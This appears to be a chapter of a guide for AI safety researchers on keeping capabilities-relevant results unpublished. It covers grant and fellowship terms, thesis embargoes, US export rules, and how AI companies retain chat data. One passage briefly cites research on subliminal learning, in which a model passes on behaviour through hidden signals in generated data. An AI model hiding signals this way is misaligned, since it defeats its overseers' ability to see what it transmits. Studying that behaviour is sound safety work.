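A foundation or public agency usually pays for a project the researcher proposed and expects reports on it. Mentored programmes, many of them nonprofits, pay people to do research for a few months under an experienced supervisor. They usually expect a paper, partly because it helps the participant find a job. Frontier labs also run fellowships, in which their staff supervise outsiders working on questions that interest the lab.

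### What public funders require

Only some public funders require publication. Under the *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2024), the standard agreement of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, individual grant recipients must publish or publicly report their outcomes within 18 months of the end of the funding. They can delay if this is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information or intellectual property, but they need ARIA's written consent to delay or suspend publication for any "other substantial reason".

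A recipient who wants to withhold results for fear of helping AI labs probably needs that consent. ARIA treats unpublished results as the recipient's confidential information, but it is unlikely to accept that the first exception therefore covers all of them, because then no recipient would ever have to publish.

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has different terms. It awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Some of the money comes from AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose standard agreement does not require publication. Recipients must send the funder a final report, but AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows code, experiments or prototypes in place of a paper.

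Recipients own their results under this agreement, but they give DSIT a permanent licence to use them in support of other projects. The licence covers everything a recipient produces during the funding period, including know-how, and allows DSIT to publish the material, sell it and let others use it. Recipients would have no right to stop DSIT from publishing a result, though it might never publish one against their wishes.

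| | ARIA's grant to an individual | DSIT's Alignment Project grant |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Within 18 months of the end of funding | None |
| Owner of the results | The researcher | The organisation that receives the grant |
| Confidentiality | ARIA promises to protect the recipient's information, with exceptions | DSIT makes no matching promise |
| Freedom of Information Act | Does not apply to ARIA | Applies to DSIT |
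| Changes to the terms | The letter has a space for agreed amendments | Not negotiable |

A researcher who includes a sensitive result in a monthly report to DSIT risks having it made public, because recipients agree that DSIT may publicise the project using anything in the application or the reports. Leaving the result out is also risky, because the researcher may then seem to have achieved little, and DSIT can demand its money back if it considers progress unsatisfactory.

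Someone working alone could not have led one of these projects. AISI invites independent teams in *How to apply*, but it requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the project's host organisation. An independent researcher can join as a consultant. The host then owns the results as far as DSIT is concerned, and the consultant's rights depend on a separate contract with the host.

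Other members of the coalition behind the fund may set different terms, so recipients have to check which funder is paying them. The fund is closed to applications, and AISI thinks a similar programme is unlikely to run in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Who reads the proposal

An application can reveal an idea before the researcher has signed anything. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder in the coalition to review and score full applications by its own criteria. Anthropic was one of the original funders, and AISI now lists OpenAI and Microsoft too, so a frontier lab's staff could read about a method months before it is published. Proposals funded by UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, reach a wider audience because their contents appear on public websites under UKRI's *Schedule 1*.

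Applicants who plan to keep results private may also score worse. AISI asks applicants how they will share their findings and whether the research fits the needs of industry or regulators.

This matters in practice because of the topics the fund supports. AISI's *Learning Theory*, one of the fund's research agendas, asks whether theory can predict how sensitive a network's weights are to its training data, which is close to the measurement in the opening example. It also asks why some learning rates and batch sizes (how many examples a network processes between updates) work better than others, and what affects the exponents in scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its size and the computing power used to train it. AISI wants to predict when training will produce a harmful model so that developers can intervene early, but an engineer could use some of the same answers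 to train a stronger model for less money.

An applicant can usually leave out unpublished results and still describe the question, the public methods they will start from and what would count as success. This is easiest in the first stage of an application to the Alignment Project, which limits the problem statement to 500 words. It is harder in the full proposal, because reviewers want evidence that the method will work.

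### The pressure to publish

Even when a funder doesn't require publication, a short programme leaves little time to replace a paper that turns out to be risky. LASR Labs, a London programme, will run for 13 weeks from January 2027. Participants spend the first week assessing possible projects. They then have 12 weeks to write a paper in teams of three or four and submit it to a conference or workshop, or post it as a preprint. If a team found the training shortcut in week nine, it would have four weeks left to find another topic and write about it.

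The teammates would also have to agree to withhold the result. LASR Labs presents the paper as evidence that participants can do research, and recommends the programme to people who want to join a technical safety team within a year. If one member withheld the result, the others would lose that evidence. The team would probably compromise by publishing a shortened version, though it is unclear how much protection that would give.

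Pivotal, another London fellowship, lasts nine weeks, and most of its fellows write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. About 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. Getting an extension relieves the pressure, but fellows hoping for one have to show good work within weeks.

Programmes reward different kinds of work. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Teixeira, its co-director for research, described its central aim as developing new concepts without the pressure of short-term applications. He favours testing ideas quickly on current AI systems, but thinks the programme should also host research that does not suit his taste. OpenAI, by contrast, says it especially wants empirical work from its fellows. A fellow who has to demonstrate an idea on a real model produces the evidence that, according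 to Wentworth, makes engineers pay attention. A programme that accepts theory may therefore protect a dangerous idea better than one that has strict secrecy rules but favours demonstrations.

Many people enter the field through fellowships. The largest figure is for MATS, which runs programmes in Berkeley and London and has supported 446 researchers, according to Kidd in *About*. That is about three-quarters of the number of full-time technical researchers in the field in 2025, although not all MATS alumni will have stayed.

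LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Their employers include the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and the OpenAI team that tests for dangerous capabilities. Some Pivotal alumni have joined Google DeepMind. Neither programme gives the share who joined frontier labs, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often labs gain unpublished ideas by hiring the researchers who had them. Labs can also learn of unpublished work through supervisors. LASR's have included Google DeepMind staff, who would hear about a team's result long before its paper came out.

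### Fellowships run by frontier labs

A lab that runs a fellowship can follow fellows' work before it is published. OpenAI's pilot Safety Fellowship began in September 2026 and ends in February 2027. OpenAI (2026) expects each fellow to work closely with mentors from its staff and produce substantial research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows receive a stipend, computing power and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. They therefore learn only as much about OpenAI's work as their mentors are free to share.

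Anthropic's programme is larger, and has supported more than 200 fellows since early 2025 to investigate some of its highest-priority safety questions. Over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. In an earlier job posting, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 65% figure may include fellows who have not had time to publish. It is also unclear from either figure whether anyone decided against publishing because a result was risky.

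Fellowships pay well. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows in Britain £2,310 a week for four months, and about $15,000 a month for computing. LASR pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, half that weekly rate, but also covers food, flights and an office. More than 40% of Anthropic's earlier fellows received a full-time job offer from the company. A fellow who hopes for such an offer has a strong reason to show their mentor everything.

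Applicants should also check which track of the programme they are joining. For January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for machine learning systems and performance, as well as safety and security. A project that improves performance could directly make training cheaper, whatever the fellow's reasons for joining.

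Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's earlier posting specifies who owns a fellow's results, or whether the company can review a paper before release. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement*, which covers contractors, gives the company all the intellectual property they develop. Fellows may have a different contract, so they need to ask what terms apply to them. Even if a fellow owns the code, the mentor will still know the idea behind it.

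A lab fellowship can still be a sensible choice for research that would do little to improve capabilities, such as a test that catches a model lying. The mentor may know which versions of the test have already failed, and can get a good one adopted. For a result like the training shortcut, a fellowship has the same drawback as a job at the lab.

### Working alone

People with grants of their own can avoid lab mentors, but they lose a colleague who could check their judgement. In the earlier bell-curve example, a lone researcher wrongly decides to publish a harmful result 16% of the time. If a second person estimates independently and the two average their estimates, this falls to about 8%. They also become half as likely to withhold a beneficial result. Giving each of them a veto instead would cut harmful releases to 2.5%, but would block about 29% of beneficial ones.

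A colleague's second opinion is less useful when the colleague makes the same mistakes as the researcher, and perhaps least useful when the colleague wants some of the credit for the paper.

It is also hard to prove to a funder that private work is any good. One alignment researcher with a personal research agenda pointed out that grant-makers have to trust someone in that position not to leak a powerful idea or profit from it. An organisation can investigate people thoroughly before hiring them and supervise them afterwards, but a grant-maker does not have the resources to do this for every recipient. The same researcher noted that ideas too dangerous to publish are a riskier investment because they have to be valuable on their own and cannot contribute to the field piece by piece.

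Posting a hash of a private document does not solve this, because the document might be worthless.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2023 that independent research was only a temporary solution for a small number of people. He expected few people with families or established careers to accept the risk. He suggested that two to five researchers work together for six months on independent funding, and found an organisation only if they got on well and had a good plan. Funders could support such groups with $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. Hobbhahn acknowledged that founding Apollo biased him towards this view. A small group would also give each member somebody to consult about a risky result.

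### Whether lab secrecy makes independent research ineffective

Independent researchers may also not know what labs have already discovered. By early 2023, MIRI's nondisclosure policy was four years old and OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work. Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, thought at the time that promising alignment research was often inseparable from capabilities research, and he concluded that the work outsiders could safely do without access to private research was mostly ineffective.

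He proposed that a safety lab, or preferably several, let independent researchers into a private research space. The researchers would sign agreements restricting what they could disclose, publish or do for competitors. They would get no salary and would not have to report on their work. The labs would gain researchers for little more than the cost of the legal and computer systems.

Leventov raised several objections himself. Most academics want to publish, so few people might join. Some independent researchers work alone because they are less committed or less able, and might contribute little. Every new member could also leak something. He thought a consortium would attract more people and could spread good habits for handling dangerous information.

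A pseudonymous writer called porby had already made a similar proposal, asked researchers about it, and found that it did not seem to solve a problem any of them had. Leventov answered that the aim was to improve coordination across the field, and that individual researchers' needs were the wrong test. But the scheme depends on individuals joining, and they are unlikely to accept such restrictions for a benefit they do not expect to notice.

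The lab fellowships offer some evidence against Leventov's pessimism. Anthropic had its fellows work mainly with open models and publicly accessible commercial ones. Their projects included the discovery of subliminal learning, in which a model passes on behaviour through hidden signals in the data it generates. Researchers can therefore do useful work without a lab's internal systems. They may still need the lab's knowledge, since mentors at Anthropic could steer these fellows away from questions the company had already answered.

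How much an independent researcher loses by working outside a lab depends on the subject. Work on the mathematics of agents requires little knowledge of how labs train their latest models, but someone studying the later stages of training could spend a year rediscovering a standard technique.

A public institute can help researchers find out whether an idea is new without giving a lab early access to a result. Researchers funded through the Alignment Project can discuss their work with an expert from AISI, whose staff have priority access to leading models and include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The expert may recognise an old idea, even if confidentiality prevents them from explaining how they know.

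### Terms to ask for before accepting

Researchers have the best chance of changing a funder's terms before they sign. They should ask to report sensitive findings privately to one named person, and find out who else may read the reports. ARIA's agreement is a reasonable model. ARIA may copy reports for its own planning but treats their contents as confidential. It can still show the reports to government departments and contractors who promise confidentiality, and must disclose them where the law requires. Grant recipients should therefore report what a result achieves and leave out how to reproduce it.

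A right to delay publication is more useful if the recipient does not need permission, because getting permission may require explaining the result. The agreement could let the recipient withhold any result for up to 12 months by notifying the funder, who would not treat the delay as a failure to finish the project. A longer delay would need approval, so that the funder does not end up paying for work that nobody ever sees.

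The researcher and funder should also name a reviewer before the work starts, because afterwards each might prefer someone likely to agree with them. The reviewer should understand how labs train models but not work for a lab. The reviewer could advise the researcher on risk, decide whether a longer delay is reasonable, and tell the funder whether the private work is good. They could also be a reference for the researcher's next job or grant. A few days of the reviewer's time would cost little compared with the researcher's salary for a year.

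Finally, the agreement should give the researcher ownership of unpublished notes, code and data, and bar the funder from publishing them without consent. Under DSIT's terms, ownership without that protection gives the recipient much less control. If a lab or host organisation stores the files, the researcher should ask who can open them and when the organisation will delete them. Some funders will refuse all of this, as AISI does for its standard agreement. A researcher can still use those funders' money for a project that would be safe to publish, and look for other funding for the risky one.

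## Doing the work as a doctorate

A doctorate pays a researcher for several years, usually three or four in Britain and five or six in the United States, so they don't need to win a new grant or fellowship every few months. Transformer puts the average computer science stipend at only about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But a student who discovers in their second year the training shortcut from the opening example can put it aside and still have time to finish a thesis on something else.

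Doctoral students can often choose their own topic, if their supervisor knows the area and can fund it. They can also choose a department where people publish slowly. In biology or astrophysics, getting a result worth publishing can take all of a six-year programme, so nobody will think it odd if a student has no papers after three years, whereas a machine learning student with the same record would probably seem to be failing. Work done in a statistics or mathematics department is also a little harder for lab engineers to find and use.

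Universities have far less computing power than frontier labs, so students are less able to produce the large demonstrations that attract engineers. But this also makes it harder for them to find out whether a result is dangerous. The student with the training shortcut might never learn whether it still works on a large network.

Academic training also encourages publicity. Supervisors and older students advise newcomers to promote each paper with talks, a blog post and a social media thread. A student who wants fewer readers has to ignore much of this advice and later explain a short publication list to employers.

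### Depositing the thesis

To graduate, a student must normally deposit a thesis with the university, which then makes it public. Most universities allow an embargo, a period during which the public cannot read the thesis, but they differ in how long it can last and what reasons they accept.

Under MIT's *Holds and restrictions on thesis publication*, students generally should not do thesis research on campus if they are not allowed to publish the results. MIT limits most holds on publication to 90 days, but it can hold a thesis for a year while it applies for a patent, or for two years if having the thesis online would prevent the author from publishing a book. A longer hold needs approval from the Vice President for Research.

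Oxford was much more generous in 2025. According to Bodleian Libraries' *Submitting your thesis to ORA*, a guide to the university's online archive, students could embargo a thesis for up to three years without asking permission. The limit was 12 months for students funded by UKRI. Under the guide, the embargo ran from the date Oxford gave the student permission to graduate.

University College Dublin (2023) does not embargo theses by default. Students have to apply for one before they submit, normally three months ahead, so someone who recognises a danger in the last few weeks may be too late. In Canada, the University of Manitoba's *Policy withholding thesis pending patent application* lets a student and adviser jointly ask for a delay while they seek a patent.

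| University | Usual maximum | Accepted reasons | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 90 days, with longer holds for MIT patents and books | Patents, business plans, government restrictions, privacy and security, other publications | Vice Chancellor, or the licensing office for MIT patents |
| Oxford, 2025 | Three years, or one year with UKRI money | None needed | Nobody, unless the student wants longer |
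| University College Dublin | Two years, sometimes longer | Later publication, confidential or sensitive material | Supervisor and the Graduate Research Board |
| Manitoba | Two years, plus one more on request | A patent application | Student and adviser apply together |

None of these universities lists the risk of helping AI labs as a reason for withholding a thesis. MIT's privacy and security category covers a thesis that could endanger its author or other individuals, so a student would have to argue that faster AI progress is such a danger. University College Dublin accepts "sensitive" material, which is broader. Oxford would consider any "good reason" for an embargo of more than three years, but the department and a committee had to approve the embargo.

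An embargo also leaves some information public. Oxford normally kept the title, author and abstract visible, and a lab would learn whom to hire from an abstract that mentions cheaper training. Even a student with a permanent embargo had to give the library a printed copy of the thesis so that academics could still consult it.

An embargo can end without anybody deciding that the thesis is safe to release. At Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) in Massachusetts, the library warns the adviser a month before an embargo expires and again a week or two before. WPI then releases the thesis unless somebody has asked for an extension. A graduate who has moved abroad should set their own reminder.

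Like any delay, an embargo achieves little if others would soon find the result anyway. Suppose a student discovers something two years before submitting and then embargoes the thesis for three years. If others would take six months on average to find it, the first two years delay it by 5.9 months, using the formula given earlier for a delayed release, and the embargo adds about three days. If it is a piece of theory that others would take five years to find, the first two years delay it by 1.6 years and the embargo adds another year and a half.

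The student can also leave the result out. A thesis usually needs two or three substantial contributions and doesn't have to include everything the student discovered. MIT expects students to try removing dangerous material before they ask for a privacy or security hold. The student can omit a result without a committee's approval or an expiry date, but may have to replace a year or more of work.

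### Ownership, supervisors and company money

Students do not always own their results. MIT, for example, owns thesis research by default if it used MIT's money or facilities. If a student and adviser want a patent, they describe the invention to MIT's licensing office, which decides whether to apply. A patent would publish the method. MIT could then, in principle, refuse to let frontier labs use it, but the student would not control that decision, and MIT would have trouble finding out whether a lab was using the method privately. A patent is therefore a poor way to protect a training method, and a student who wants to keep a method private should find out what they have to report to the university.

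A supervisor often knows about a result before the student decides what to do with it. The supervisor may need papers for the next grant, have promised a public funder to publish, or work part-time for an AI company. A student who wants an embargo at Dublin or Manitoba also needs the supervisor's support. Co-authors have their own interests, especially students who need the same paper to graduate. Before starting a project, the group should agree whether one member can stop publication and what the others would get in return, such as a share of a safer paper.

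Companies that pay for research often want some control over what students publish. If the research contract covers patentable work, the University of Manitoba's *Academic Calendar* requires advisers to tell students about publication restrictions before the thesis research begins. WPI can delay a thesis for up to 180 days so that a sponsor can work with the student and adviser to remove confidential information. These rules help a company keep its own information private but don't stop it from using what the student discovers.

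An internship at a frontier lab is riskier still, because the student works with the lab's staff on the lab's systems, and the contract will probably give the lab whatever the student produces. A student with a private method should not use it there, even to save time. They should also keep dated evidence that the method predates the internship, such as a cryptographic hash of their notes.

A sponsor could instead help a student withhold results from the labs. South Dakota Mines' *Restricted Thesis* allows a "proprietary thesis" if a nondisclosure agreement already covers the work. The university defines a sponsor as any person or organisation that provided money, data or facilities, so an AI safety nonprofit might qualify. But in the United States, such a nondisclosure agreement can change which laws apply to the research.

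### How US export rules treat private research

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates technology exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes technology from the EAR if it comes from fundamental research and "is intended to be published".

The regulations count work in science, engineering or mathematics as fundamental research if scientists would normally publish such results and share them widely with others in the field. The researchers must also not have agreed to any limits meant to protect commercial secrets or national security. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that the research qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Students can send drafts to foreign co-authors, editors and other researchers doing fundamental research, as long as they intend to make the work public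 if a journal or conference accepts it.

Under a note in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), technology becomes subject to the EAR once researchers choose to keep it "restricted or proprietary", if it falls within the regulations' general scope, which includes all items in the United States. The note makes no exception for researchers who want to keep a result from AI labs for safety reasons.

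The student won't necessarily need a licence. BIS has authority over any technology that is subject to the EAR, but other parts of the regulations determine whether a particular export needs a licence. Technology that is subject to the EAR but not on BIS's control list is classified as EAR99, which people can usually export without a licence. A general training method might be EAR99, but the student should ask the university's export control office before relying on this.

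The change matters most when a student works with people from other countries. If someone in the United States shares technology covered by the EAR with a foreign person, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export, and sharing the technology in conversation is enough. US permanent residents generally do not count as foreign persons, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*.

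A student who keeps a method private may need an export licence to explain it to a Chinese labmate over lunch. They need one if the method is on the control list and BIS requires a licence to export it to China, but they would not if they were discussing fundamental research they intended to publish. Such conversations are common. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that at least 57% of computer science doctoral students in its 2025 survey were nonresidents.

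Export rules can apply to foreign students' own discoveries too, because sending or taking technology out of the United States is also an export. According to an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a doctoral student whose work wasn't fundamental research would need a licence or a licence exception before sending a copy abroad. Under the current text, the student would first check whether that export requires a licence.

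Excluding foreign colleagues doesn't solve the problem. According to Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, a project loses the exemption if it accepts citizenship-based limits on who can join or lets a sponsor approve its publications. A student who promised to let a safety nonprofit decide what they publish would therefore probably lose the exemption, even if the nonprofit had good reasons.

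A short delay is harder to classify. The regulations allow a temporary delay to protect patent rights, and they let a sponsor check that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets, but they include nothing about delays for AI safety. A student who postpones a paper for six months and has written down a publication date can reasonably argue that they always intended to publish. That argument is weaker if the student has postponed it indefinitely. If the student later drops every restriction and is free to publish, the work can qualify for the exemption again.

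### How long a doctorate takes

A student who starts a five-year programme in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. The plan assumes that the research question will still matter then and that answering it will still require human researchers.

Many AI safety researchers doubt that they have time for a five-year doctorate. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing papers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields.

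Access to models is another concern. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Transformer notes that access varies even inside the companies, and that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

A simple calculation shows how much the decision depends on a student's forecast. If there is a probability h each year that AI progress makes the planned research useless, the chance that it is still useful after five years is

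(1 − h)⁵

This is 77% if h is 5%, 59% if h is 10%, and 33% if h is 20%. These odds matter a lot to a student who enrols mainly for the qualification, because most of the benefit comes at the end. They matter less to someone who would do the same research on a grant, since each year's work can be useful on its own and the student can leave early. A doctorate therefore suits slow theoretical work better than experiments on the latest models, which may be out of date before the thesis is finished.

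### Where AI doctorates go to work

Many graduates will take their unpublished ideas to companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 62.75% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, and 31.59% into academia. From 2022 to 2024, the number entering industry hardly changed, rising from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share of those entering industry, academia or government fell from 77% to 65%.

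Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea that AI experts are abandoning universities. But the trend may not have lasted. Among departments that reported every year, industry's share of US graduates with known jobs fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. These figures, from CRA, cover all computing doctorates, not just those in AI.

Across the whole 2025 survey, 935 of the 1,515 graduates whose employment was known went into industry. Employment was unknown for another 578, so industry's true share could be between 45% and 72%.

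High pay is one attraction of AI companies. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported that companies were offering some new graduates pay traditionally reserved for directors and executives. The professors Fortune interviewed disagreed about whether universities faced a brain drain.

Neither CRA nor Stanford HAI separates frontier labs from other employers, so their figures overstate the risk that a graduate will take an idea to a frontier lab. Someone who joins a bank, for example, will probably never use a new way to train language models. But if a graduate does join a lab, an embargo offers little protection, because it stops other people from reading the thesis while the author can still use what's in it. Candidates may have to give a talk about their research at the interview, even before they are hired, so students should decide beforehand which results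 to leave out.

### The dispute over academia

Safety researchers disagree about whether they need universities. Transformer's article on the field's insularity argues that researchers worried about AI catastrophe built their own system of training programmes, funders and online forums. This let them work faster, but they gave up some of the outside scrutiny and public trust that academic scientists have.

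According to the article, many researchers, funders and lab staff live and work close together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so a few ideas can come to dominate. Dan Hendrycks, for example, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. A university student can get criticism from people who do not depend on the same funders or share their assumptions.

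A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything that might make it look bad. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and the chance that a paper would be refused affected which projects people were willing to start. A university is less likely to suppress a result that embarrasses a lab, which matters to a student whose work shows that a lab's safety method fails.

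Academic review of technical papers is difficult and unpaid, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said people have usually seen the big machine learning papers on Twitter before the conference. By then, review can do little to control who reads a result.

Readers who replied to Transformer were divided. One wrote that most MATS scholars do publish at major conferences, and that the rest do work that academics find uninteresting. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date, because safety research now takes place in companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

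In the harshest reply, the writer called academia "entirely captured and useless" and described scientists who nearly finish a project, apply for a grant to do it, and pretend they haven't started. The writer was complaining about waste, but this habit would also give a student a long period in which nobody expects a paper.

Someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the article. They thought the field had a start-up mindset and spent too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions. Another reader wanted safety research to move as fast as possible and be shared openly, and suggested that informal research blogs could help.

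The replies show that the field is less isolated than the article suggests, but publishing at machine learning conferences does not provide all the criticism the article calls for. The reviewers are often machine learning researchers and have little time for each paper. A doctoral student can get closer attention from a supervisor and examiners, who have to judge several years of work and may come from other fields.

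A doctorate lets a few experts examine a sensitive result before the public sees it. They normally examine only the thesis, so a student who leaves out the training shortcut won't get their criticism of it. The student could ask one examiner to read the omitted chapter privately, after checking whether that person works with a lab and whether sharing it would count as an export.

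## Keeping unpublished work private

A researcher who holds back a result still has to work on it, and ordinary work creates copies of it. Suppose the researcher with the measurement from the opening example has told only two colleagues about it. In one week, the researcher pastes a failing script into an AI assistant, sends the colleagues a link to a draft, uploads the code to an online repository, gives a talk about a related project, and submits a harmless part of the work to a workshop. At a party that Friday, somebody asks what the researcher is working on.

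Sharing unpublished work with an AI assistant requires the most care, because a frontier lab may run the assistant. When researchers share a result elsewhere, a lab usually learns of it only if one of its staff is present or somebody passes it on.

### What AI companies keep

Whatever a researcher types into a commercial assistant goes to the company's servers. The company could use this text only by having staff read it or by training a model on it. The account's terms affect how likely each is.

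Since autumn 2025, Anthropic has asked people with consumer accounts whether it may train models on their chats. If they agree, it can keep the chats for up to five years. If they refuse, it removes a chat within about 30 days of the user deleting it. Even then, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends Anthropic the whole conversation as feedback, and Anthropic keeps chats longer if they break its usage rules.

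Anthropic's business terms also cover developer accounts, which an individual can open. These terms bar Anthropic from training on customers' data without permission. Some organisations also arrange zero data retention, under which Anthropic normally stores nothing after the model answers.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as standard for its strongest models. It keeps prompts and answers for 30 days because, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains, some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker tries hundreds of variations of a prompt. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, but that Anthropic does not train on this data. The rule covers the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, including Claude Fable 5.2, which joined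 the list in November 2026.

OpenAI and other rivals kept zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch*, and Anthropic's customers complained. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes as storing the records in cloud systems the customer controls. Anthropic is introducing it in phases from autumn 2026 and meanwhile lets eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero retention. A researcher working alone is unlikely to qualify.

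| Anthropic account | What it stores | Who may read it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Chats until the user deletes them, then for about 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Authorised staff, for example after a safety flag or feedback | If the user allows it |
| Business, using a Fable model | Prompts and answers for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after a safety flag | Only with the customer's permission |
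| Zero retention, using a model not on the list | Normally nothing after the answer | Normally nobody | No |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Records in the customer's own cloud storage | The customer, by default | No |

When a reviewer opens a conversation from a business customer that previously had zero retention, Anthropic records it in a log that reviewers cannot alter. But safety researchers are probably more likely than most customers to trigger a review, because they write prompts designed to make models lie or misbehave. Anthropic may also keep a flagged conversation past the 30-day deletion deadline.

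OpenAI's 2025 terms allowed it to train on consumer chats unless the user opted out, but it did not train on business data by default. Google warned Gemini app users that human reviewers read some chats, and that it could keep those chats for up to three years even if the user deleted them.

A court can also override a lab's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to new conversations until late September, but exempted enterprise and zero-retention customers.

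One chat is still unlikely to give a lab the training shortcut. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a reviewer checking chats for misuse may know little about training methods. But if a chat did help the lab, the researcher would probably never find out.

### Older models and local models

An organisation can keep zero retention by using one of Anthropic's less capable models, such as Claude Opus 5. The loss in quality depends on the task. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 solved 52.6% of a set of scientific research tasks and Opus 5 solved 29.0%. On a set of programming tasks, the scores were 55.8% and 52.3%. Opus 5 would be nearly as good at fixing the script, but much worse at planning and running the experiments.

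A researcher can avoid sending anything to a lab by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machine. The memory needed for the weights, in gigabytes, is about

N × b / 8

where N is the number of weights in billions and b is the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 20 billion weights needs about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which a good laptop can provide. Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, needs about 500 gigabytes, which usually means a server with several expensive processors.

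Models small enough to run on a laptop can correct a paragraph or fix a short function, but they may be slow, and they are much less reliable than the best commercial models on long programming tasks or subtle proofs. Researchers can compare the two kinds of model on a published problem similar to their unpublished one. Renting a server makes larger models affordable, but the researcher then has to trust the company that owns the server.

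A program on the researcher's computer may still use a model hosted elsewhere. Claude Science, an Anthropic tool, runs on a laboratory's own machines and keeps large datasets there, but it sends Claude the context it needs for each step, according to R&D World. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, told The Scientist that the tool seemed to do more of its analysis locally, which he thought would help researchers who care about privacy even if it made computations slower. But the context for a single step could contain the whole idea behind the training shortcut. A researcher can check whether an assistant runs locally by disconnecting the computer from the internet and seeing if it still answers. Even a local model's web searches can reveal the subject of the work.

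Researchers can get help with many tasks without revealing their unpublished work. For example, they could reproduce an error in a few lines of unrelated code and show only those lines to a commercial assistant. But asking the assistant whether their measurement finds examples that are no longer worth training on would reveal the result.

### The dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery

In September 2026, a biologist publicly asked whether Anthropic had benefited from unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. Anthropic had announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude agents found a new enzyme system in DNA data with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a gene-editing tool that grew out of the discovery of odd repeats in bacterial DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found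 it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. The announced system has a long row of repeats beside the enzyme's gene, and nobody knows what it does.

In a New York Times article also published by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had spent four years studying the same enzymes as Anthropic. The team had not published its findings, but had shared unpublished information with Claude, which it regularly used to write code and draft papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Mestre's worry that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Anthropic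 replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the enzyme system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts.

Hunt (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. According to Recul's summary of the article, Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", but he did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction had contributed more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implied. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

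The similarity between the two findings is weak evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Much of the genetic data behind his research came from public databases, so another group could have found the same pattern there. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many researchers already knew about these systems.

Anthropic's denial covers the two obvious routes, training and staff access, but outsiders cannot check it. If Mestre had a consumer account and had allowed training, Anthropic's terms would have permitted it to train on his chats, and he would have only the company's word that it did not.

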